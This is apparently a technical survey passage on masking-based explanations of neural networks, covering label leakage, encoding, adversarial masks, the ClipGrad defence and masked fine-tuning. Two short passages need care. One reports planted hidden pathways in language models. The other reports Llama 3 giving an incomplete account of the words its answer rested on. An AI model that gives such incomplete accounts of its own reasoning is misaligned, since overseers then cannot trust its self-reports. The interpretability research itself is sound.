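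The second lemma concerns *control-flow features*, the features that determine which others matter. Suppose a, b and c are fair coin flips recorded as 0 or 1, and the answer is a if c = 1 and b if c = 0. The selector can keep only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0. The predictor repeats the value it receives and is always right, even though the mask never includes c. By the lemma, when the answer follows a decision tree whose branches end in distinct sets of features, the preferred solution leaves out the features that only choose the branch. In a medical example from the paper, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The explanation would show the scan or the X-ray but not the blood test.

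*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) showed that the branches don't need distinct features. The selector can keep c when c is 0 and hide it when c is 1, and the predictor can learn that a hidden c means 1. This leaves c out of half the explanations without losing accuracy. In tests on synthetic data with a similar switch, INVASE included the switch for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%, close to the 50% that this encoding would give.

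### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues proposed training the predictor on random masks instead. In EVAL-X, their method for evaluating explanations, each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, regardless of the input. Which pixels are kept is therefore unrelated to the digit during training, so the predictor cannot learn to infer the digit from the mask. If training succeeds, the predictor outputs the correct probability of each answer given only the values it receives.

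REAL-X uses the same kind of predictor to train a selector. The selector is trained to keep few features while still getting the predictor to give the right answer a high probability, but its choices never affect how the predictor learns. For comparison, BASE-X uses REAL-X's optimiser but trains the selector and predictor together.

| Method | MNIST accuracy with its own predictor | MNIST accuracy with EVAL-X | How often it kept the switch in a synthetic task |
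|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 24.3% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 41.1% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 35.0% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 100% |

The difference between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that separate training, rather than a better optimiser, prevented most of the encoding. REAL-X still lost seven percentage points with EVAL-X, even though both predictors trained on random masks. Its selector may have fitted peculiarities of its own predictor. In the synthetic task, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

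On chest X-rays, EVAL-X was only 52% to 54% accurate when given the selections of the three jointly trained methods, which is close to chance because the task has two almost equally common answers. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' explanations of 50 X-rays, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08. The ranking shows that REAL-X's selections looked useful to experts, which is evidence of plausibility.

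A predictor trained on random masks may be unreliable when an explanation keeps only a few features. If each of 784 pixels has a 50% chance of being kept, nearly every training mask keeps between 350 and 434 pixels, so the predictor is almost never trained on a mask that keeps 30. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained on each set of features, but this check is practical only when there are few sets. Choosing the number of kept features at random before choosing the features themselves, as Ra-NEM does, would include more small masks in training.

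### Encoding with a separately trained predictor

Separate training stops the predictor from learning a code, but the selector can still reveal something through its choice. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, defined the problem precisely. Let S be the selected set and x_S the values in it. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

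p(y | x_S) ≠ p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

In other words, knowing that the selector chose these features changes the probability of the answer, even after we know their values. In the coin example, if we know only that a = 1, the answer is 1 with probability 0.75. If we also know that the selector chose a, which it does only when c = 1, the probability rises to 1. To explain a model rather than the data, we take y to be the model's output.

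The definition covers three kinds of encoding that earlier work had described informally. In position-based encoding, the location of the selected feature conveys the label, as when the selector picks pixel j for digit j. In prediction-based encoding, the selector picks a value that suggests the right label for the wrong reason. For example, from "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", it could select only "terrible", which suggests a bad review but describes the day. In marginal encoding, the selector omits a control-flow feature such as c.

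EVAL-X gives its best possible score only to explanations that do not encode the answer. But when no explanation can reach that score, for example because the number of features is limited, an encoding explanation can score higher than a non-encoding one. Puli and colleagues proposed STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α times the information that the selector's choice adds about the answer, given the selected values. They proved that a large enough α makes any given encoding explanation score below any given non-encoding one, and they set α to 20.

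The table shows both scores for the coin example. The EVAL-X score is the average natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

| Explanation | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Always a | No | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | Yes | −0.29 | −4.60 |
| c, and whichever of a and b it selects | No | 0 | 0 |

EVAL-X correctly ranks the complete explanation first, but when explanations are limited to one feature, it ranks the encoding explanation first. STRIPE-X corrects this. In practice, other models have to estimate both terms, and α magnifies any error in the penalty, so an error of 0.03 would change the score by 0.6.

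REAL-X had the same weakness as EVAL-X. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature on synthetic data with a switch, it produced the third kind of explanation in the table for at least 80% of inputs. It also produced that kind of explanation for every image in a set where a colour determined which of two animal photographs supplied the label.

Encoding can also occur without a trained selector. In the same study, the researchers gave the language model Llama 3 sentences about a day and a film, followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked it for the sentiment towards the film and all the words it based its answer on. For more than 70% of the inputs, it listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

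### Selecting features without leakage

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) sets a stricter standard that rules out both *label leakage* and *feature leakage*. Label leakage is the same as encoding in Puli and colleagues' definition. Feature leakage occurs when the choice of which features to show reveals the values of hidden ones.

They illustrate both with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The answer is their sum.

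| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | What the selector shows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Feature 1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Feature 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Feature 2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each selection corresponds to a single answer, so a predictor can always be right even though the selector hides 62.5% of the values. For example, if the predictor receives only "feature 2 = 1", it can infer that feature 1 is 0, because otherwise the selector would have shown feature 1.

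Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it selects. Changing a hidden value or the label must not change that probability. The selector in the table fails this test because changing feature 1 from 0 to 1 while it is hidden changes the selection.

Their method, *sequential unmasking without reversion* (SUWR), meets the condition by never giving the selector access to hidden values:

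1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the values revealed so far.
3. If not, choose one or more new features from the same information and reveal them.
4. Repeat up to a fixed number of steps, without ever hiding a revealed feature again.

In the coin example, SUWR could reveal c first and then a or b, depending on c. The explanation would have to include c because the selector needed it to choose between a and b.

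They tested the methods on ten features, each 0 or 1, for which they could closely estimate the best accuracy possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit when selecting certain numbers of features, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted the answer perfectly from two features, although the answer depended on all ten. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it. On a separate synthetic benchmark, SUWR always kept the switch and found at least 97% of the relevant features. In one of the tasks, however, 20% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 10.2% for INVASE.

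Under this condition, the first choice cannot depend on the input, so SUWR starts every photograph with the same patch or with one drawn at random from the same distribution. When features can take any combination of values, a selector limited to one feature cannot adapt its choice to the input. SUWR also trains its own predictor, so its guarantee applies to that predictor's decisions rather than those of an existing model.

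Feature leakage is not always harmful. Suppose a classifier needs either "great" or "liked", and a mask shows "great" whenever it is present and "liked" otherwise. A mask with only "liked" then reveals that "great" is absent. This is feature leakage, but it is harmless because "liked" alone is enough for the prediction. If a mask is meant to show a sufficient set of features, avoiding label leakage matters more.

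### Random replacements during joint training

In Hide&Seek, Ellinson and colleagues returned to joint training but replaced hidden values with random draws from each feature's usual distribution, so the predictor has no fixed marker that identifies the hidden features. The masks are soft, and the size penalty starts near zero and grows during training so that the network learns to predict before it learns to hide features.

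On synthetic tasks with a switch feature, Hide&Seek selected the switch for a median of 100% of inputs. The average stayed above 99.4% even when the features were strongly correlated. But on harder data, which combined real credit-card features with artificial labels and a switch, between 28% and 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible in an idealised version with binary masks and replacements that depend on the visible features. The masked inputs would then have the same distribution as real ones, so the predictor could not tell them apart. But they treat the selected set as fixed, and the selector chooses it after seeing the input. Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the selector keeps it only when it is 1. After random replacement, it will be 1 in 75% of masked inputs instead of 50%, and any 0 must have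 been 0 originally. The experiments are therefore better evidence for Hide&Seek than this argument.

The paper also describes REAL-X as free of leakage because its predictor trains separately, and in the paper's tests REAL-X always found the switch. But the two 2024 studies found that it leaks. The number of features allowed probably explains much of the disagreement. In the coin example, adding c to a raises the predictor's log probability from −0.29 to 0. REAL-X would therefore include c if the penalty per feature were below 0.29, but it could not under a limit of one feature.

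### Explanations that favour one class

An explanation can also mislead by showing only the evidence for one answer. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) studies *class-dependent* methods, which produce a different attribution for each class. Most popular methods are class-dependent, including a preservation mask that maximises the score of one class.

They proved that if such a method has access to the true label, its selected features can predict the label better than the whole input can. It does this by hiding features that point to other classes, which makes the label look more certain than it was. Using the model's predicted class instead prevents this leakage of the true label on average, but for a particular input, the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

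In one example, a patient's estimated chance of returning to hospital, based on the discharge notes, is 55%. Removing "denies" from "denies chest pain" could raise the estimate to 80%. A preservation objective that maximises this probability would reward the omission.

Jethani and colleagues recommend *distribution-aware* methods, which keep the probabilities of all the classes close to their original values. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. A mask that changes a class's probability from 55% to 80% has a divergence of 0.159, while one that changes it to 57% has a much better divergence of 0.001. The rate-distortion objective and SEAMS also penalise scores that overshoot the original.

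### What can go wrong when the explained model stays fixed

A model with fixed weights cannot learn that pixel 3 means "3". This rules out arbitrary codes between a selector and a predictor, but other faults are still possible.

| Fault | Predictor trained with the selector | Predictor trained on random masks | Explained model fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a code, such as pixel j for digit j | Yes | No | No |
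| Omitting a switch without any loss of score | Yes | No | No |
| Omitting a switch when the mask must be very small | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hiding evidence against the chosen class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exploiting odd responses to masked inputs | Less likely | Less likely | Yes |

The coin example shows why the size limit matters. Suppose the fixed model outputs a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and coin flips replace the hidden values. For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the average score for the output 1 is 0.5 with nothing kept, 0.75 with only a, and 1 with a and c. With a penalty of 0.1 per feature, a preservation mask keeps both a and c. With a limit of one feature, it keeps only a, although the output also depends on c. If the kept values guarantee the output whatever replaces the hidden ones, the choice of features can't give any more information about that output. This kind of encoding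 is therefore a risk mainly for masks too small to guarantee the output.

The positions of the kept features can also encode the answer if the model already responds to the shape they form. For example, a mask network could preserve a "balloon" prediction by keeping an oval patch of sky. If the classifier still predicts a balloon when the same mask is applied to an unrelated photograph, the shape is probably responsible. A mask found by a separate search for each image can have the same fault, because the search also uses the output it has to preserve.

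Finally, a mask network can correct a fixed model instead of explaining it. Phillips and colleagues explained a model that predicts how well molecules dissolve. The model's typical error was 0.846 with the original input and 0.831 with the masked input. The difference is small and the dataset had only 1,128 molecules, so it may be chance. But the mask weights could exceed 1, so the mask network could amplify parts of the input as well as hide them. Training the mask network to reproduce the model's output, including its mistakes, would no longer reward it for correcting them.

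## Preventing masks that trick the network

A mask can create a pattern as well as hide one. Suppose a detector for vertical stripes scores a row of eight pixels by taking the average brightness of pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7 and subtracting the average brightness of pixels 2, 4, 6 and 8. A photograph of a blank white wall has a brightness of 1 everywhere, so it scores 0. If removed pixels are replaced with black, the mask 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 creates stripes that weren't in the photograph and raises the score to 1, even though the pixels it keeps are unchanged.

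*Adversarial examples* arise in much the same way. These are images to which an optimiser has made small changes, often invisible to people, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. An attacker changes the pixels directly, while a mask controls how far each pixel moves towards its replacement. A mask with one value per pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph lets the optimiser adjust 50,176 numbers to change a single output.

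Fong and Vedaldi showed in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that masks do trick the network in practice. In one photograph, a deletion mask put sharp marks in the sky instead of removing a pole. In another, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, even though it had to work with constant colour, noise and blur. Constant colour and noise made the problem worse than blur did, because they allow sharper contrasts.

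### Coarse and smooth masks

The early defences made such patterns harder to draw. Fong and Vedaldi combined three of them:

- **A low-resolution mask.** The optimiser adjusts a grid of 28 × 28 values, which the method enlarges eightfold and blurs. This leaves 784 numbers to adjust instead of 50,176.
- **Jitter.** Each step shifts the mask by a random distance of up to three pixels. In the stripe example, a shift of one pixel changes the score from 1 to −1, so a mask that shifts half the time gains nothing on average.
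- **A total-variation cost.** This penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. Fong and Vedaldi cubed the differences, so a sudden jump from 0 to 1 costs 1, while ten steps of 0.1 cost only 0.01 in total.

The total-variation penalty needs its own weight to balance it against the score and the size penalty. Fong and colleagues avoided this in extremal perturbations by allowing only smooth masks. Their optimiser adjusts the values on a coarse grid, and each value produces a bump that is highest at its centre. The mask value at each pixel is the greatest height that any bump reaches at that pixel.

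Suppose a full bump has heights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the grid values are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The mask is then 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. Ordinary blurring with the same shape would give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so no pixel would be fully visible. Fong and colleagues proved that the mask can't change faster from pixel to pixel than the bump does. If the bump changes by at most 0.1 per pixel, no mask can give the blank wall a stripe score above 0.1. The proof covers the exact maximum, but the program uses a smooth approximation that spreads the gradient over more grid values.

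Smoothness rules out fine patterns but not large shapes, such as the oval patch that looks like a balloon.

### What smooth masks miss

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) defined mask artefacts as edges that appear in the masked image but not in the original. Its *hallucination score* is the number of pixels on such edges divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. For a photograph of a barn, a mask with no smoothness constraint produced an artificial barn. Across 500 photographs, unconstrained masks had very high hallucination scores, while the smooth masks of extremal perturbations scored close to zero.

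However, smooth masks can't separate fine details from their surroundings. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, the strings and the child are too close together for a smooth mask to keep only the harp. Kolek and colleagues isolated the harp with ShearletX, which rewrites the image as a sum of short strokes of different sizes, positions and directions. The mask sets how much of each stroke to keep. They proved that, for idealised images with unlimited resolution, weakening strokes cannot create new edges, such as stripes on a blank wall.

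In practice, ShearletX created a few artificial edges, somewhat more than smooth masks did, and took about five times as long. The proof also applies only to the finished explanation. During the search, the classifier receives random noise in place of the hidden strokes.

### Limiting each neuron to its original activity

Another defence constrains the network's activations rather than the mask. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) proposed FGVis, which gives every pixel a separate mask value for each colour channel. It requires each neuron's activation on the masked image to lie between zero and its activation on the original image. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 on the original image may have any value from 0 to 2 on the masked one, and an inactive neuron must stay inactive. The idea is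 that each neuron detects some feature, so the masked image should contain only features that were already in the original.

When a neuron is outside its range, FGVis sets the gradient passing through it to zero, so the search can't use that neuron to improve the mask. The model still computes its output as usual.

Wagner and colleagues tested the rule by asking for explanations of classes that were not in the image. They took 1,000 photographs that the classifier had recognised with at least 99.5% confidence and used the least likely class as the target, with no penalty on mask size. Without the rule, the search always found a mask that made the network predict the absent class, on all four networks. For example, one network classified a masked photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, as a limousine with a probability of 1. With the rule, the search succeeded for 0.2% of photographs on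 VGG16 and for none on the other networks.

They also started from a completely black image and tried to make the network predict each of 998 classes. A mask can create patterns in a black image because it mixes each pixel with the average training colour, a shade of grey, in amounts that can differ between pixels. The search again succeeded every time without the rule, but for at most 0.1% of classes with it.

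The fine masks also kept the yellow colour of school buses but mostly the edges of minivans, a difference that smooth masks could not reveal. Wagner and colleagues checked this by swapping the colour channels of the original photographs. The classifier still recognised 83.3% of the minivans it had originally got right, but only 8.3% of the school buses. This test is useful evidence because it doesn't involve a mask.

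### High insertion scores through rerouting

A mask that tricks the network by drawing a pattern is easy to spot when the target class is absent from the image, but it may look like an excellent explanation when the target is the class the network originally predicted. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* studies the second case using Ensemble Quantile Optimization, the method from an earlier section that learns nested masks to maximise the insertion area.

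With no defence, the method had by far the highest insertion area in the study. On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, it reached 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50, while the best existing methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. The undefended method also scored higher with blur as the replacement for both learning and testing the maps, reaching 0.888 on 500 photographs, compared with 0.628 for a version with the strictest defence.

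The undefended method scores best on insertion area, but Zhang and McMillan argue that it often does so by *rerouting*, in which the masked image restores the output through internal features that the original prediction did not use.

Their first piece of evidence is the black-image test. They ran the method on a black image 999 times per network, once for each class except the one the network already predicted. An attempt succeeded if the requested class became the top prediction. The undefended method succeeded for 92.8% of classes on AlexNet, 94.7% on VGG16, 97.1% on ResNet50, 97.9% on GoogLeNet and 100% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network.

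These results show that the optimiser can make the network predict almost any class without evidence from a photograph. The second test examines whether it also does this when explaining a real photograph, where evidence for the class is available.

### The clean-support ratio

The second test asks whether a mask's insertion score depends on the same internal channels, or pattern detectors, as the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan used one of the last layers, which has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50, and followed these steps for each photograph:

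1. Run the original photograph and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set each channel to zero in turn and find the one whose removal lowers this probability most.
3. Leave that channel at zero and repeat the search among the remaining channels, until the probability is at most half its original value.
4. Compute the insertion area again with all the selected channels set to zero.
5. Divide the new area by the area for the intact network.

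Suppose the original probability is 0.90, and removing three channels one after another lowers it to 0.72, 0.58 and 0.41. The procedure stops because 0.41 is below 0.45, half the original probability. If the insertion area falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the *clean-support ratio* is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. A high ratio means the score depended little on the channels that supported the original prediction.

The undefended method's masks scored best on insertion. Without the original supporting channels, they kept 79.3% of their score on VGG16 and 82.2% on ResNet50. Masks from the other methods in the main comparison kept 35.7% to 42.4% on VGG16 and 38.2% to 45.8% on ResNet50.

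Two checks support this result. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG16 left every method's score almost unchanged, with ratios of about 0.995, so the number of removed channels does not explain the drop. Zhang and McMillan also repeated the test on VGG16 with three layers and three stopping points. In all nine combinations, the undefended method's ratio was at least 0.25 higher than any other method's.

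A high ratio can still have more than one cause. The optimiser raises the class score without an upper limit, so it may strongly activate channels that only weakly supported the original prediction. The procedure stops once the probability has halved, so it can leave those channels in place. The score would then persist because the optimiser exaggerated existing evidence, rather than because it found an entirely new route through the network.

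The activations are consistent with some exaggeration. In the last block of ResNet50, the undefended method's mean squared difference from the original activations was 1.494, compared with at most 0.817 for any other method. But its cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of activations regardless of their overall size, was 0.592. By that measure, it was closer to the original than integrated gradients (0.485), though not as close as RISE (0.654).

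### ClipGrad

Zhang and McMillan's defence, ClipGrad, also filters gradients. It works as follows:

1. Run the original photograph and record the activation h of every neuron in the chosen layers.
2. At each step of the search, run the masked photograph and record the new activations h̃.
3. Work backwards from the class score to find whether raising or lowering each neuron would improve the objective.
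4. If that change would move h̃ further from h, set the neuron's gradient to zero. Otherwise leave it alone.
5. Pass the filtered gradient back to the previous layer, and finally use it to update the mask.

The rule comes from adding a penalty for the distance between h̃ and h, weighted by the size of the gradient. Let γ be the gradient of the loss with respect to h̃. The combined gradient is

γ + |γ| · sign(h̃ − h)

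Suppose h = 2, h̃ = 3 and γ = −0.4. Because the gradient is negative, raising h̃ would reduce the loss, but it would also move h̃ further from h. The two terms are −0.4 and +0.4, so they cancel. If γ = 0.4 instead, lowering h̃ would reduce the loss and bring h̃ closer to h, and the terms add up to 0.8. This doubling only changes the step size, so ClipGrad keeps the original 0.4.

The strict variant, *value matching* (VM), blocks moves away from the original activation in either direction. The relaxed variants block fewer moves:

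- *Inactivated value matching* (IVM) blocks only rises above the original activation.
- *Activated value matching* (AVM) blocks only falls below it.
- *Inactivated binary matching* (IBM) blocks only rises in neurons that were inactive on the original photograph.

The table shows how each rule treats a single neuron. It includes the FGVis rule for comparison.

| Original activation | Current activation | Proposed change | VM | IVM | AVM | IBM | FGVis |
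|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Rise | Block | Block | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 2 | 3 | Fall | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 2 | 1 | Rise | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | 1 | Fall | Block | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |
| 0 | 0.5 | Rise | Block | Block | Allow | Block | Block |

The second row shows a weakness of the FGVis rule. Once a neuron's activation has risen too far, the rule also blocks the gradient that would bring it back down.

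These rules only stop the search from using a neuron's gradient to move its activation further away. They don't directly limit the activation, which can still change as a side effect of other changes to the mask.

### Results for each variant

Zhang and McMillan combine ClipGrad with Ensemble Quantile Optimization and call the result FEI. The table compares variants of FEI with the undefended method and two existing methods. A low ratio and a low black-image rate suggest less rerouting.

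| Method | Insertion area, VGG16 | Insertion area, ResNet50 | Ratio, VGG16 | Ratio, ResNet50 | Black-image rate, VGG16 | Black-image rate, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 0.822 | 94.7% | 97.1% |
| IBM | 0.566 | 0.626 | 0.423 | 0.458 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AVM | 0.557 | 0.601 | 0.424 | 0.413 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| VM | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.360 | 0.422 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
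| IVM | 0.489 | 0.561 | 0.365 | 0.417 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.473 | 0.516 | 0.368 | 0.408 | – | – |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.357 | 0.382 | – | – |

All four variants brought the ratio down to about the level of existing methods but lost some insertion area. Apart from the undefended method, IBM had the highest insertion area in the study on both networks, and it also had the highest on both networks in a second set of tests, on photographs of birds. VM lost more insertion area but was the most consistent on the black-image test, with rates of at most 0.1% on all six networks. ClipGrad also improved deletion. On VGG16, the deletion area fell from 0.185 without a defence to 0.117 with VM and 0.081 with IBM.

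One test is not enough, because AVM's ratio on VGG16 looks normal even though it could produce 95.2% of classes from a black image. AVM never blocks a rise in activation, so the search can activate whichever neurons produce the new class. The same rule produced only 0.1% of classes on ResNet50 and 20.7% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Zhang and McMillan suggest that skip connections, the type of activation function and normalisation affect how far such rises spread, but they did not isolate the cause.

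The defended maps were also more coherent and more stable. Zhang and McMillan called a map fragmented if its largest connected piece contained less than a quarter of the top 20% of pixels. All 100 undefended maps were fragmented, compared with none of 300 VM maps and 23 of 300 IBM maps. When Zhang and McMillan repeated the search with different random replacement colours, the top regions of the VM maps overlapped by 91% on average. Each VM map took 1.58 seconds, versus 6.34 for RISE and 33.50 for extremal perturbations.

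The filter matters most in the early layers. Applying VM only to the first few layers of VGG16 gave an insertion area of 0.550 and kept the activations fairly close to the originals. Applying it only to the later layers gave 0.430 and changed the activations more, probably because changes in the early layers had already spread forward.

When Zhang and McMillan used the older FGVis rule in their own optimiser, it did as well as VM on the black-image test, with a rate of 0.1% on all four networks they tried. They did not compare the two rules on insertion area or the clean-support ratio, so the advantage of letting neurons return to their original values remains unproven.

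### Why extremal perturbations did not show the fault

Extremal perturbations also optimise a mask to raise the class score, but their ratios of 0.368 and 0.408 are ordinary, so optimisation alone doesn't cause rerouting on this scale. Their restriction to smooth masks probably explains the difference, since the undefended method can set every pixel separately. Zhang and McMillan note that without such restrictions, extremal perturbations and FGVis would also optimise only a target score.

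This explanation is plausible but untested. The two methods also differ in their replacements and how they control the mask's area, among other things. The published black-image results do not cover extremal perturbations. A direct test would relax the smoothness of extremal perturbations in stages and measure the ratio at each stage.

### Limits of the tests

The clean-support ratio has no threshold that separates a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Every masked image changes the network's internal state somewhat, and even RISE, which does no optimisation, keeps only 36% to 38% of its insertion area without the supporting channels. Zhang and McMillan therefore use the ratio to compare methods rather than to certify that a single explanation is faithful.

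Setting channels to zero can also create internal states that never normally occur in the network, which is the same out-of-distribution problem that affects black pixels. Replacing each channel with its average value instead sometimes gave ratios above 1, apparently because the average contained evidence for a class. Zhang and McMillan did not try replacing the channels with activations from another image.

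The ratio worked less well on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On this network, the test hides the patches that supported the original prediction instead of removing channels. The undefended method had a ratio of 0.453 and VM had 0.397, but two existing attribution methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, had ratios of 0.467 and 0.462, so the test did not distinguish the undefended method from them. The evidence of rerouting on this network comes mainly from the black-image test, where VM reduced the rate from 99.5% to 0.1%, and from differences in activations.

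All the experiments used image classifiers that assign one label per picture, and they replaced hidden pixels with zeros, blurred pixels or a solid colour. More realistic replacements might leave less room for rerouting. The experiments also did not measure how often rerouting happens in text models, where a mask usually cannot blend a word with its replacement as freely.

### When a different route matters

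An explanation can be correct even if the masked image produces the prediction through different neurons than the original. Suppose a classifier normally recognises a bird by its beak, but has backup neurons for plumage that become active only when the beak is hidden. A mask that keeps only the plumage preserves the prediction through these backup neurons. It correctly shows that the plumage is enough for the prediction, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network relied on the plumage in the original photograph. ClipGrad would discourage this mask because it activates neurons that were originally inactive. That helps identify what the network originally relied on, but could hide a correct answer about which features are enough for the prediction.

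Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, likewise argue that whether a change does harm depends on the claim being made. They studied experiments that change a network's internal state directly rather than masking its input. A change is harmless to claims about the output if it does not affect what later layers compute. For example, if the next layer only adds two neurons together, changing their activations from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3 leaves the sum unchanged. ClipGrad would still treat both changes as departures from the original. Grant and colleagues call a change pernicious if it activates hidden pathways that produce the expected output by a different mechanism.

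Researchers disagree about how common such pathways are. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing part of a language model's internal state can produce the expected behaviour through a normally dormant pathway, an effect they called an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method.

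Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. Liu and Chen then used distributed alignment search, which learns which part of a model's internal state to copy from one sentence to another to change the answer. The optimiser was not instructed to look for the pathways, but on a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on them, provided that individual neurons in the pathways left their normal range.

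Liu and Chen could not identify these false successes by measuring how far the changed state was from natural ones. On the same task, the false successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. But on GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, which supports ClipGrad's approach of constraining many layers. Liu and Chen had no reliable way to detect pathways in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. ClipGrad may miss these too, because it checks neurons one at a time.

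In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when the search could not use the directions that normally carried the answer. Hidden pathways therefore seem to matter most when an optimiser cannot succeed in the usual way, as happens when someone asks for a mask for an absent class.

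The objective can be part of the problem. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that copying a learned part of a language model's state often changed the output more than copying the whole state. On one film-review task, the part had three times the effect of the whole. They proved that the effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. The part's large effect shows that the rest had an opposing effect, not that the part explains the behaviour especially well.

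Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the effect of the whole instead of rewarding larger effects. Ensemble Quantile Optimization also rewards ever higher scores, so optimizing masks to match the original score instead might reduce rerouting. Rerouting would still be possible, since the mask that keeps only the bird's plumage could match the original score exactly.

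## Adapting the model so that its masks can be trusted

The methods described so far leave the explained model unchanged and restrict the mask, the replacement or the search. But many of the problems arise because the model has never learned to handle inputs with parts missing. Several methods therefore train the model on partly hidden inputs, so that such inputs are no longer out-of-distribution. This changes the model's weights, so one objection is that the masks now explain a different model.

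### Training on randomly masked text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examined the problem with testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. They argued that when hiding a word lowers the score, the drop may have little to do with what the model learned, even though hiding the word caused it. Suppose we train a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, then explain it by replacing the word with a mask token. Every masked input is the same token, which never appeared in training. The model's score for it depends largely on random starting weights and training settings, but readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

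The paper's remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training text, with the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On one dataset, it raised accuracy on texts with randomly hidden words by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of what replaced the hidden words almost stopped mattering.

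However, the explanations often scored worse. On a set of yes/no questions, the comprehensiveness of masks found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues argue that this is no reason to prefer the ordinary model. It responds erratically to masked texts, which makes it easier to find words whose removal reduces its confidence to 0. Its better scores therefore partly reflect the erratic responses that the training removes.

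*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) extended the idea to any amount of masking. Its *masked fine-tuning* leaves half of each training batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, it picks a masking rate between 0% and 100% and hides that share of the words at random. The paper applied this method to two sizes of RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words, on 16 classification datasets.

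Masked fine-tuning did not lower average performance on complete texts, although it took roughly twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two synthetic datasets. Training only on masked texts reduced performance. When every word is hidden, a model should do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common class. Masked fine-tuning passed this check, but ordinary fine-tuning failed it. A statistical test of the adapted models' internal activations also did not detect masked texts as unfamiliar inputs, though such a test cannot prove that an input is familiar.

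Comparing explanations takes little computation with the adapted model. Madsen and colleagues tested nine importance measures by hiding the highest-ranked words in steps and recalculating the ranking after each step. The score is how many percentage points lower accuracy is, on average, than when random words are hidden. The table shows seven of the nine measures on two datasets. A *signed* measure separates words that support the prediction from words that oppose it, and an *absolute* measure does not.

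| Importance measure | Film-review sentences | Questions about short stories |
|---|---|---|
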